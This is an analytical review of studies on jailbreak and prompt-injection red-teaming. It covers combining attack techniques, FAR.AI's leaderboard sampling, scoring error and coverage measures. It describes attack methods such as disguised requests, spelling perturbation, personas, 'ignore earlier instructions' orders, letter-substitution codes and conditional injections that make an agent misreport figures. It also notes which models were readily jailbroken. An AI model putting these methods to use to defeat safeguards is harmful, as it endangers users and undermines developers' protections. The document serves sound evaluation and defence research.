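*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reports an even larger effect, but with a weak baseline. It tested attacks on three open models protected by SAGE, a defence that tells a model to assess each request before answering it. One attack disguised the request's structure and succeeded on 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.2% of single tries. The other randomly changed the spelling and, with a hundred tries per request, succeeded on 3%, 0% and 0% of 100 requests. The combination, a hundred tries of the disguised request, succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15%, which is 9 to 68 times the sum of the two separate rates.

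That sum includes only one try of the disguise, while the combination is tried a hundred times. If every try on every request had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred tries would succeed on 99% of requests even if the two techniques didn't interact. The same calculation gives 83% and 20% for the other two models, so the combination did worse on all three than repetition alone would predict. In reality, repetition helps less than this because some requests are much harder than others. The result is good evidence that single tries understate the danger of a technique, but not that the two techniques reinforce each other.

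The team also ran a fairer experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with a hundred tries in every condition. They varied whether the request was disguised and whether its wording changed between tries. The table shows how many of the 100 requests were jailbroken with no defence and with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests.

| Condition | No defence | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52 | 5 |
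| Changed wording | 69 | 52 |
| Disguise | 95 | 13 |
| Both | 99 | 57 |

With the screening model, the combined techniques succeeded on 57 requests out of 100. Adding their separate success counts gives 60, and treating them as independent attempts gives 58, so there is no sign that the techniques reinforce each other. With no defence, the separate counts add up to 112 out of 100, which is impossible. Adding the counts is not a meaningful comparison when the separate techniques already succeed on most requests.

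The defence changed which technique mattered. Against SAGE, the disguise raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67, and rewording the requests as well had no clear further effect. Against Llama Guard 3, rewording disguised requests raised the number from 13 to 57, while adding the disguise to reworded requests made no clear difference. A red team that recorded the model's name but not the defence around it could draw the wrong conclusion about either technique.

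### Combinations that added little or did harm

Two further tests used prompt injections. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote injections for 90 tasks. In one example, a buyer's message misleads an agent into paying too large a refund. Some injections targeted one part of the agent's decision, for example by inventing a rule or misstating a fact. For each task, the researchers also wrote a compound attack that targeted several parts at once.

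Averaged across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, the six kinds of single attack succeeded 12.4% to 21.2% of the time, and the compound attack succeeded 21.8% of the time. With 450 compound runs, the standard error is about two points, so the compound attack's lead over the best single kind is well within sampling error. If the six kinds worked independently, an attacker who tried each once would succeed on about 67% of tasks. That figure is too high because some tasks are easier to corrupt than others, but an attacker with several attempts would probably still gain more from varying the argument than from putting every argument in one message.

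Defences didn't change the results much. The team repeated the tests with seven defences, making eight conditions including the one with no defence. The compound attack beat the best single kind of attack in only four of them. These comparisons are approximate because not every task had all six kinds of single attack.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found that adding techniques to an attack can weaken it. They tested 510 injections on Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list instead of writing text. They preregistered hypotheses about two familiar additions to an injection: a marker that labels the message as important and an order to ignore earlier instructions. They ran every injection with neither addition, with each one alone, and with both, five times per version.

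The importance marker lowered the average probability of the attacker's chosen action by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.0), and the order to ignore earlier instructions lowered it by 3.2 points (1.4 to 6.0). In a separate run, the two together lowered it by 3.4 points, close to the sum of 3.8, so their effects were roughly additive. Jev chose the attacker's action in about 2% of cases without the order and never with it, which is too few successes to measure an interaction in its actual choices.

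The same wording had strengthened attacks on some agents built on language models. Jev works differently from a chatbot, so these additions may not weaken attacks in general. Still, the result shows that a red team shouldn't assume an attack with more techniques is a harder test, since a technique that backfires can hide a weakness.

### Whether the effects carry over to other models

In the experiment by Bugnot and colleagues, no pair of techniques beat both of its parts on all three models. They conclude that gains from combining techniques depend on how each developer trained its model. This may be right, but chance would produce the same pattern. If 14% of the 132 pairs passed on each model purely by chance, we would expect about 0.4 pairs (132 × 0.14³) to pass on all three. A pair with a real but small advantage could also miss the threshold on one model because of sampling error.

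Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a combination that did carry over to other models. They added a persona to the persuasion attack, which raised its success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points on each of five models, including models they had not used to search for the persona. They refined the persona over 40 rounds, whereas Bugnot and colleagues rewrote each prompt once per technique. Careful construction may therefore matter as much as the choice of techniques.

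*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested whether the route by which an injection attack enters has the same effect on every model. It covered 6,830 attempts on 13 models, using two routes. Allowing the effect of the route to differ between models greatly improved the statistical fit, with a test statistic of 1,036 where chance would give about 12. The route that was more dangerous for one model was often safer for another. This interaction is between a route and a model rather than between two techniques, but it shows that it is risky to assume an effect found on one model will carry over to another.

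A red team can therefore reuse its list of pairs on a new model, but not the results from the previous model. If it skips the pairs that failed on the previous model, it should report them as untested.

### More than two techniques

Bugnot and colleagues combined no more than two techniques because larger combinations would have required too many prompts. Their twelve techniques form 1,320 ordered triples, which would take 686,400 prompts per model, ten times as many as the pairs. Their results therefore can't rule out attacks that need three techniques.

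In an older study, Doumbouya and colleagues grouped 10,460 automatically generated attacks on six models by their number of primitives, and found that success rates generally rose with the number. This seems to contradict the results for pairs, but the two studies built their attacks differently. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, while Doumbouya and colleagues used a search, which can favour combinations that work. The attacks with more primitives may also have contained stronger ones, so the trend doesn't show that adding a technique to a given attack makes it more effective.

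A controlled test would compare each combined attack with every subset of its techniques, including none. The detective-novel attack combines three techniques (a scene, an editor claim and a Welsh translation), so it needs eight versions: the plain request, three single techniques, three pairs and the full attack. Each added technique doubles the number of versions, so an attack with six techniques needs 64. Testing 520 requests in each version would take 33,280 prompts for one attack on one model.

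## Tests of deployed models: sampling from millions of combinations

A red team can't test every combination of 67 primitives, but it can test a sample. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 attacks out of more than 100 million possible combinations. Hundreds of these attacks reliably jailbroke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none reliably jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The sampling rules are simple enough that readers can estimate which combinations the test covered and how much they can conclude when no attack reliably jailbreaks a model.

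### From 67 primitives to 100 million attacks

Each attack has exactly one core strategy, and everything else is optional.

| Role | Primitives | Number per attack | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | one | carries the request |
| Augmentation | 21 | any number | supports the request |
| Transformation | 17 | none or one | changes the form of the text, or turns it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | none or one | presses for more after the model's first reply |

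Timm and colleagues allow only one transformation per combination because models often can't parse text that has been transformed twice. This limit and others, such as those against combining two core strategies or two follow-ups, rule out 404 of the 2,211 pairs of primitives and leave 1,807.

The number of complete attacks is much larger. There are 23 core strategies, 18 transformation options (counting "none"), seven follow-up options and 2²¹ ways to switch the augmentations on or off, which multiply to about 6.1 billion combinations. The team puts the number of valid combinations in the hundreds of millions, so its other compatibility rules must exclude more than 80% of that total.

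The augmentations account for nearly all of the space's size. Without them, there would be only 23 × 18 × 7 = 2,898 combinations. Adding a 22nd augmentation would roughly double the space and halve the share that any unchanged test had sampled. The share of all possible attacks that a red team has run is therefore a poor measure of coverage, and counting pairs and triples is better.

The team took most of the primitives from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and invented a few. They usually kept the idea but rewrote the text, since developers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. This makes the test harder than one that reuses famous jailbreaks word for word, because a model may resist the published wording of a technique and still be vulnerable to a new version.

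### Two samples and three rounds of testing

The random sample has 1,000 attacks, 43 or 44 for each core strategy. A program chose each attack's augmentations, transformation and follow-up at random. One experienced red-teamer designed the 500 attacks in the expert sample and also divided them equally among the core strategies. The red-teamer chose the other parts from experience, repeatedly using techniques with a good record and leaving out those they expected to do badly.

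The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain has 72 requests. Half are technical and would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half are less technical but openly malicious.

Testing 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million prompts, so the team tested in three rounds and judged each domain separately. To pass the first round, an attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests. To pass the second, it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

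The first round uses 240,000 prompts for four models and should discard few effective attacks. An attack that succeeds on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight. One that succeeds on 10% has about a 0.5% chance, so the round removes nearly all weak attacks before the more expensive later rounds.

### Errors in the scoring

Three automated evaluators, all based on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and amount of harmful detail. An attack on a request counted as successful only if the answer passed all three. Team members also labelled 600 answers by hand. The evaluators agreed with the final human labels 89.0% of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

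These figures may slightly overstate the evaluators' accuracy. The miss rate was 28.5% before the team rechecked the 84 answers on which the evaluators and the human labels disagreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can correct human mistakes that counted against the evaluators, but it can't find answers that the humans and the evaluators both got wrong.

A high miss rate makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the evaluators missed 23.6% of the successes of every attack, an attack with a true success rate *p* would be expected to score

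0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*),

which reaches 75% only when *p* is about 98%. The miss rate is probably lower for the strongest attacks, since otherwise 385 of the 500 expert attacks could hardly have passed on Grok 4.5. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The problem is worst in biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would be expected to score 67% and fail. This may partly explain why no attack was universal for biology on any of the four models. Filters are another likely reason. When the team sent the biology requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's API rejected at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok 4.5's rejected at least 80%. Biology attacks can still pass under this scoring, as ten expert attacks did on the earlier Grok 4.3.

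The miss rate is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The 600 hand-labelled answers included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but none of those 200 was a real jailbreak, so the evaluators had none to miss.

The evaluators also didn't check whether the answers were correct. This could matter for composites, because a complicated prompt may distract the model and make its answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by applying 28 jailbreaks, some of which stack several techniques, to science questions with known answers. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, but Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost only 7.7%. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced performance more. An extra technique may therefore make an answer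 more likely but less accurate, though the loss in strong models is too small for a developer to rely on as a safeguard.

### Results

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random sample (1,000) | Expert sample (500) | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
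| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude. Per attack, the advantage is about 12 times for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are higher than the ratios of the raw counts because the expert sample was half as large.

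Repeated attempts can't explain these results. The team sent each request ten times with no jailbreak and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The expert's successes must also have involved many core strategies. With an even split, each of the 23 strategies accounts for at most 22 of the 500 attacks, so the 385 successes against Grok 4.5 must have used at least 18 strategies, and the 231 against Gemini at least 11. Grok 4.5's weakness was therefore not limited to one or two kinds of story or document.

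The successes were not all distinct, however, since the expert reused favourite techniques. Timm and colleagues have a way to correct for this, which they use in a more detailed cost estimate but not in the counts above. They measure the overlap of two attacks as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any primitive common to every attack. If *n* attacks have equal weight, the effective number of distinct ones is

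*n*² / (sum of the overlaps between all ordered pairs, including each attack with itself).

For ten attacks with nothing in common, the effective number is 100 / 10 = 10. If each pair overlaps by half, it is 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A developer who fixed the shared part might stop most of the ten at once. Any report that counts successful composites would be more useful if it included the effective number.

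FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal biological jailbreak for that model, and most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.

### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but the July results don't cover the models that Google and OpenAI released in November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes them. It reports that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons.

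These figures can't show whether the newer models have universal jailbreaks. A model could average 5.7% because every attack works about one time in 18, or because about one attack in 18 is a universal jailbreak that works every time and the rest never work.

Another weakness of the leaderboard is that it scores only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) later corrected this with a safety index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. One of the index's five parts tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index gives a better idea of whether a model is both safe and usable, but it is hard to tell from a combined score which techniques, or pairs of techniques, got through.

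### Which primitives helped

Timm and colleagues measured each primitive's contribution by its marginal lift, which is the success rate of the attacks that include the primitive minus the success rate of those that don't. Suppose a red team runs 1,000 random attacks on the detective-novel model, half of which include the claim to be the editor. If 8% of the attacks with the claim get an ending and 5% of the others do, the claim's marginal lift is three percentage points.

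They calculated each primitive's lift from the random sample, where the program chose the primitives independently. In the expert sample, a weak primitive could look strong because the expert always paired it with a good one. The random sample also provides a fair check on the expert's judgement. The five primitives the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lift, and five the expert left out had negative or close to zero lift.

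Marginal lift is an average, so it can hide interactions. If the editor claim adds ten points to attacks with a book club scene and takes ten points from an equal number with a courtroom scene, its lift is zero. A red team that then dropped the claim would lose the combination in which it helps. Some of FAR.AI's primitives similarly helped with some models and domains but not others, while a few helped consistently.

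The red team could use the same 1,000 attacks to look for interactions between augmentations. If each augmentation appeared in half of the attacks, then for any pair, about 250 attacks would contain both augmentations, 250 only the first, 250 only the second, and 250 neither. An interaction estimated from these four groups has twice the standard error of a marginal lift because the groups are smaller. With 210 pairs to check, the red team would also need to retest the most promising ones.

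### Whether the two searches found the same weaknesses

Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the two samples across ten combinations of model and domain, using only Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both samples ranked the ten combinations in the same order. They conclude that the expert made better use of the weaknesses that random search had already exposed and did not uncover different ones.

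The correlation is good evidence that random search can show which domains a developer has defended badly, but much weaker evidence that the two searches exploited the same technical weaknesses. If a model has strong filters for biology and weak ones for explosives, almost any set of attacks will succeed less often in biology. The correlation could therefore be high even if the random attacks succeeded through translation and the expert's through fiction. Both samples also used the same core strategies in the same proportions, which makes agreement more likely. A more direct test of shared weaknesses would compare the two searches' success rates for each core strategy or each pair of primitives.

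### What 1,000 random attacks cover

The random sample certainly covers every core strategy, but its coverage of pairs depends on luck. There are 23 × 18 = 414 pairs of a core strategy and a transformation, counting "none" as a transformation. If all 18 options are equally likely and every pair is valid, the chance that a given pair never appears in its core strategy's 43 or 44 attacks is about

(17/18)^43.5 ≈ 8%.

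The sample would therefore miss about 34 of the 414 pairs. A planned set of 414 attacks could include them all.

The figure depends on how often the program left out the transformation. If it did so half the time, each of the 17 real transformations would have only a 1 in 34 chance of appearing in an attack, and the sample would miss about 27% of the real pairs. But if the compatibility rules exclude some pairs, there are fewer to cover and each gets more attacks.

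Coverage of triples is much lower. There are 2,898 possible triples of a core strategy, a transformation and a follow-up. Each attack contains exactly one, so 1,000 attacks can cover at most 34.5% of them. Random choice repeats some triples, so the expected coverage is about 29%.

The augmentations are easier to cover because one attack can contain many of them. If each appeared in half of the attacks, every pair would appear about 250 times and every triple about 125 times. But an average attack would then contain ten or eleven augmentations, and some may interfere with each other. If each appeared in only a tenth of the attacks, every pair would still appear about ten times, but the sample would miss about 37% of the triples.

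FAR.AI could replace these estimates with exact percentages by counting the combinations in its own list of attacks, without revealing any prompts.

### What zero successes can prove

As with repeated trials of a single attack, a run of failures only sets an upper limit on the share of attacks that would succeed. If universal jailbreaks made up 0.3% of the space, 1,000 random attacks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A red team that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%.

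In a space of 100 million combinations, an upper limit of 0.3% means that the result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The calculation assumes that the sample is representative of the space and that the scoring recognises every universal jailbreak. If the scoring recognised only half of them, the limit would double to 0.6%.

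How the successful attacks are distributed matters more than how many there are. Suppose one particular core strategy always broke GPT-5.6 Sol when combined with a particular transformation. A random sample of this design would miss that pair about 8% of the time. If the weakness also required a particular follow-up, the sample would miss it about 71% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it would take about 8,650 random attacks, whereas 2,898 planned attacks would be certain to include that three-part combination.

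The cost floor of $14,000 depends on the same reasoning. When random search finds nothing, the team's formula takes about three as the highest number of successes that could plausibly have been expected in the sample, and calculates the cost per success from that figure. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the floor would have doubled with no change to the model. The detailed estimates give the same floor for biology on Grok 4.5, a model that is easy to break in every other domain. The floor also assumes an attacker who searches this catalogue at random, and someone with a better method might pay much less.

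A result of zero also applies to a model together with its filters. Claude Fable 5's API rejected every unmodified request, in all five domains, before the model wrote anything. If the same filters stopped most of the jailbreaks, few of the combinations reached the model. This makes no difference to an attacker who has to get past the whole system, but Anthropic couldn't use the result to judge how the model would behave if someone found a way around the filters.

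*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* rightly describes a clean result as a floor, not a certificate of safety. The test is better at proving that a model is weak. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, which puts the share between about 5% and 8% and would mean millions of them across all the combinations.

### Why combining techniques looks better here than in the pair experiment

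Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks often become more effective when attackers combine techniques, and they recommend that developers test combinations. But Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs of techniques work no better than the stronger technique alone. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies built, chose and judged their attacks differently.

FAR.AI designed its primitives to fit together by giving them separate roles. An attack has one core strategy to convey the request, and a persona or a follow-up can support it. Bugnot and colleagues paired any two of their twelve techniques, even when both reword the request, so some pairs failed before reaching the target model.

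How the combinations are chosen matters even more. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, so the closest equivalent in FAR.AI's study is the random sample, in which 93.7% of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and 98.2% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were not universal. When an expert picked the parts, most attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that most combinations are mediocre but someone with experience can find the good ones.

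The studies also differed in their targets, as Bugnot and colleagues chose old models, while FAR.AI attacked 2026 systems that can have several layers of defence. Combining techniques should help more against layered defences, since each technique can target a different layer, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

The two definitions of success measure different things. Suppose a scene extracts 90% of the endings from the detective-novel model, and adding the editor claim reduces that to 80%. The pair is a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's standard, but it fails the test used by Bugnot and colleagues because the scene did better alone. If the scene instead extracts 1%, the claim 2% and the pair 4%, the pair passes their test but is far from universal.

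The first case is a problem for anyone who reads the leaderboard as evidence that combining techniques helps. Each core strategy is a complete attack that can run alone, so some of the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 might have worked as well, or better, with nothing added. The random sample can't show whether they would have, because it would contain hardly any core strategies on their own. The marginal lifts show that some additions make attacks more successful on average and others make them less successful. Running the 23 core strategies alone on all 360 requests would show how much the other parts contribute. This would take 8,280 prompts per model, a small addition to the 60,000 in the first round.

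### Even coverage or expert judgement

The expert was clearly better at finding jailbreaks quickly. A red team would need an average of about 16 random attacks to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's attacks, it would need one or two for Grok 4.5 and two or three for Gemini.

The expert's attacks are harder to interpret when they all fail, because the expert didn't choose them at random and they can't be used alone to calculate the share of the whole space that works. Their failure may still be stronger evidence of safety than the failure of random attacks. If the expert were 12 times as likely as random search to find a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, as was the case on Grok 4.5, then zero successes in 500 would put the share in the whole space below about 0.05%, instead of 0.3%. But we have little reason to trust that ratio on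 a model nobody has broken. The expert learned what works from vulnerable models, and the developers of the strongest models may have trained specifically against the attacks the expert favours.

The expert also omitted at least five of the 67 primitives, so the expert sample covers at most 62 (93%) and includes no pairs that involve an omitted one. A primitive with poor marginal lift may be useless, or it may work only in a combination that nobody has tried, and a sample that omits it can't show which.

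FAR.AI compromised by requiring an even split across core strategies and leaving everything else to the expert. This worked well, because the expert might otherwise have refined one strong strategy 500 times and learned little about the other 22. A red team could extend the idea to transformations by planning 414 attacks that pair every core strategy with every transformation, adjusting for any invalid pairs. The expert would then choose the augmentations and follow-ups most likely to make each attack work. With FAR.AI's budget of 1,500 attacks, that would leave 1,086 for random sampling. If none of those succeeded, the statistical upper limit on the success rate would be below 0.3%.

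## Comparing coverage scores with the failures found

Red teams aim for high coverage because they expect it to reveal more weaknesses. Qin and colleagues found that in ordinary software, test sets covering more combinations did detect more faults. There is less evidence for AI models, and it is more mixed. In the most complete experiment, tests spread evenly over the combinations found more failures than random ones, but fewer than tests concentrated where failures were likely. Variety may matter more when a developer trains a model on the attacks a red team found.

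### A complete set of combinations

A researcher needs the results of a complete set of tests to measure what a smaller set misses. Wan and Wang built a complete set in M3-Test, for models that answer questions about images. They used five kinds of image change, such as blurring, and five kinds of text change, such as typos, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had one unchanged version, 20 with only the image changed, 20 with only the wording changed, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed. Four open models each answered all 441 versions of 1,500 questions, giving about 2.6 million answers.

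The failures in M3-Test are ordinary errors, not jailbreaks. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photo was slightly blurred or when the question contained errors like those of text-scanning software, each change alone, but answered "Brown" with both. Jailbreaks may be distributed differently, but the experiment does show how well a coverage score predicts failures when the complete results are known.

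Wan and Wang focused on questions that a model answered correctly in all 41 versions without a joint change. Qwen2.5-VL did this for 540 questions, but it failed 155 of them (29%) in at least one of the 400 joint versions. Qwen3-VL failed 170 of 658 (26%). The models failed only about 0.5% of the individual joint tests, so an average over all tests would have made both look almost perfect.

The pairwise guarantee depends on the choice of factors. If the changed image and the changed question are the only two factors, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. If the type and strength of each change are separate factors, there are 25 + 4 × 20 + 16 = 121 pairs, and 25 tests are enough to cover them. The table uses these four factors and shows the share of the vulnerable questions that each set of tests found.

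| Set of tests | Number of tests | Pairs covered, out of 121 | Found on Qwen2.5-VL | Found on Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | about 88 | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 25 | 121 | 53% | 57% |
| Both changes at full strength | 25 | 46 | 59% | 63% |
| Both changes at equal strength | 100 | 109 | 78% | 78% |
| Complete | 400 | 121 | 100% | 100% |

The full-strength tests cover only 38% of the pairs, yet they found more vulnerable questions than the covering arrays. The arrays and the complete set both score 100%, but the arrays missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. Under the two-factor definition, any set of 25 tests covers 6% of the pairs. That score better reflects how much remains untested, but it doesn't help a tester choose between sets of the same size.

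The covering-array figures are averages over 64 arrays. On Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found 41% of the vulnerable questions and the best found 61%, although all 64 have the same coverage score.

The arrays' lead over random tests may be slightly inflated. Weak text changes sometimes left a short question unchanged, and Wan and Wang skipped these duplicates in the first two rows. For the arrays, they replaced the duplicates with the strongest remaining tests. The full-strength row has no replacements, so its lead over the arrays is probably understated. When Wan and Wang treated the full-strength tests the same way, they found 65% and 68%.

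Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures worked better. With 25 tests per question, this strategy found 81% of the vulnerable questions on both Qwen models when the history came from the same model's results on other images, and 80% when it came from the other three models. Collecting the other models' results from scratch takes more than 300,000 queries, but a developer who has tested earlier models already has them. Results from other models might be less useful for jailbreaks, since Bugnot and colleagues found no pair of techniques that outperformed both of its component techniques on all three models they tested.

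In M3-Test, 14% of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength tests still failed another joint test on Qwen2.5-VL, and 11% did on Qwen3-VL. Among questions that passed 100 equal-strength tests, the figures were 8% and 7%. Many of the missed failures were only one step below full strength. Each strength level was a fresh set of edits, so a weaker set of typos could alter a word that the stronger set had left unchanged. A red team faces the same problem with a level such as "book club scene", because a model that resists the most forceful version of the scene may not resist a milder one.

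The number of failures found also depends on the length of the list. If Wan and Wang had listed only three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change, a complete test would still have had 100% coverage, but it would have found an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL's screened questions vulnerable, instead of 29%.

Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure on the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes became failures. They also reviewed 71 failures that were each the sole basis for a question's status, and judged 57 (80%) to be valid.

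### Coverage inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internal states can measure coverage of those states instead. This approach seemed promising in 2024, when *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* reported that the internal states of Llama 2 7B Chat formed separate groups for ordinary questions, plain harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. A detector based on internal activity distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary questions with an average accuracy of 93.61%.

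This is useful for spotting attacks, but it doesn't show that a test set with higher internal coverage finds more weaknesses. The jailbreaks in the grouping experiment came from GCG, whose meaningless strings may produce unusual internal states in a model whether or not they work. Several measures were also too slow to calculate for a large model, and the internal states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes.

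Later results have been discouraging. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found that internal coverage barely separates errors from harmless noise. Wan and Wang judged test sets by the failures each set exposed, citing earlier evidence that higher neuron coverage doesn't reliably mean better defect detection.

### Filling a gap on purpose

The gaps an audit finds matter only if attacks that fall in them succeed. After finding missing pairs in nine injection benchmarks, Chang and colleagues wrote attacks with less common properties and tested them. For each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, they chose an attack at random. A language model then rewrote each case so that the attack took effect only when a condition was met, stayed on the user's topic, and changed the content of the agent's work but not its choice of tools.

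Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice. An ordinary injection might tell the agent to email the invoice to a stranger. An injection with the three properties might tell it to report the wrong total, but only if the user asks about that invoice.

None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, with or without a defence. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded without a defence. The table also includes Meta-SecAlign 70B, a separate model trained to resist injections.

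| Protection | How it works | Successful rewritten attacks, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 (17.5%) |
| CaMeL | plans separately from untrusted text and restricts tool use | 1 (2.5%) |
| PromptArmor | uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 3 (7.5%) |
| DeBERTa detector | uses a small classifier to detect injections | 3 (7.5%) |
| MELON | compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task | 8 (20%) |
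| Meta-SecAlign 70B | relies on the model's own training | 7 (17.5%) |

MELON hides the user's task and checks whether the agent still behaves the same way, which would suggest that planted text is controlling it. An injection triggered only by a particular request may stay inactive during this check, which could explain MELON's poor result. But MELON's figure differs from the undefended agent's by a single case, so the experiment can't show that MELON made the agent less safe.

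CaMeL's figure was low, but the agent also completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with it, compared with 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 90% with PromptArmor. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent never produced the work they were meant to corrupt.

With 40 cases, the true undefended success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly because the original attacks had all failed against it, which guaranteed a baseline of zero. That choice can't fully explain the rise from zero to seven, because Meta-SecAlign showed the same rise.

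A more serious limitation is that all three properties changed together, so the experiment shows that the original 40 cases gave false reassurance but not which gap was responsible. Separating the properties' effects would take eight versions of each case, or 320 in total. The rewriting could also change the attacker's goal and the user's task, and getting an agent to misreport a number may be easier than getting it to send an email. A useful control would be to have the same language model rewrite the 40 attacks without adding any of the properties.

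### Why one success rate hides coverage

Researchers often publish only the success rate of an attack's best variant. This leaves out how well the other variants work, and whether they break the same requests. Suppose a red team tries two attacks on ten detective novels, with three variants of each attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 reveals the ending of | novels 1–5 | novels 1–5 |
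| Variant 2 reveals the ending of | novels 1–3 | novels 6–8 |
| Variant 3 reveals the ending of | novel 1 | novel 9 |
| Best success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Mean success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Novels broken by any variant | 50% | 90% |

Attacks A and B have identical lists of rates, and therefore the same best rate and mean, but an attacker who tries all three variants gets five endings with attack A and nine with attack B. Blocking variant 1 would fully protect only novels 4 and 5 from attack A, but it would protect five of the nine novels exposed to attack B.

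Maple and colleagues call the share of requests broken by at least one variant union coverage. If *S*(*v*) is the set of requests that variant *v* breaks and *P* is the set of all requests tested, then

union coverage = |⋃ *S*(*v*)| / |*P*|.

Maple and colleagues also propose a variant sensitivity measure, (best rate − mean rate) / best rate. It is 0 if all variants work equally well and close to 1 if the best one works far better than the rest. In the example it is (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4 for both attacks. They want researchers to publish these two numbers along with the rate for every variant, a practice they call distributional reporting.

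They calculated the measures for two attacks on 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses a language model to refine each prompt. They tested nine variants of it, combining three styles of argument with one to three rounds of refinement. Bijection learning uses examples to teach the target a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 variants, which differed in the number of letters changed and the number of examples.

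| Attack and model | Variants | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

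For bijection learning, the best variant's success rate is five to seven times the mean, so it is a poor estimate of a typical variant's rate. It also understates how vulnerable Llama 3.1 8B is, because the variants together succeeded on more than twice as many requests as the best one alone.

On all three models, the best variant used a "code" that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request arrived in plain English after some examples. The variants that did change letters together broke only 12% of requests on Qwen3 0.6B and 16% on Llama 3.1 8B. A red team that attributed the full 85% or 43% to coded text would credit the wrong technique. It could avoid this by calculating the union separately for each technique and sending the plain requests equally often.

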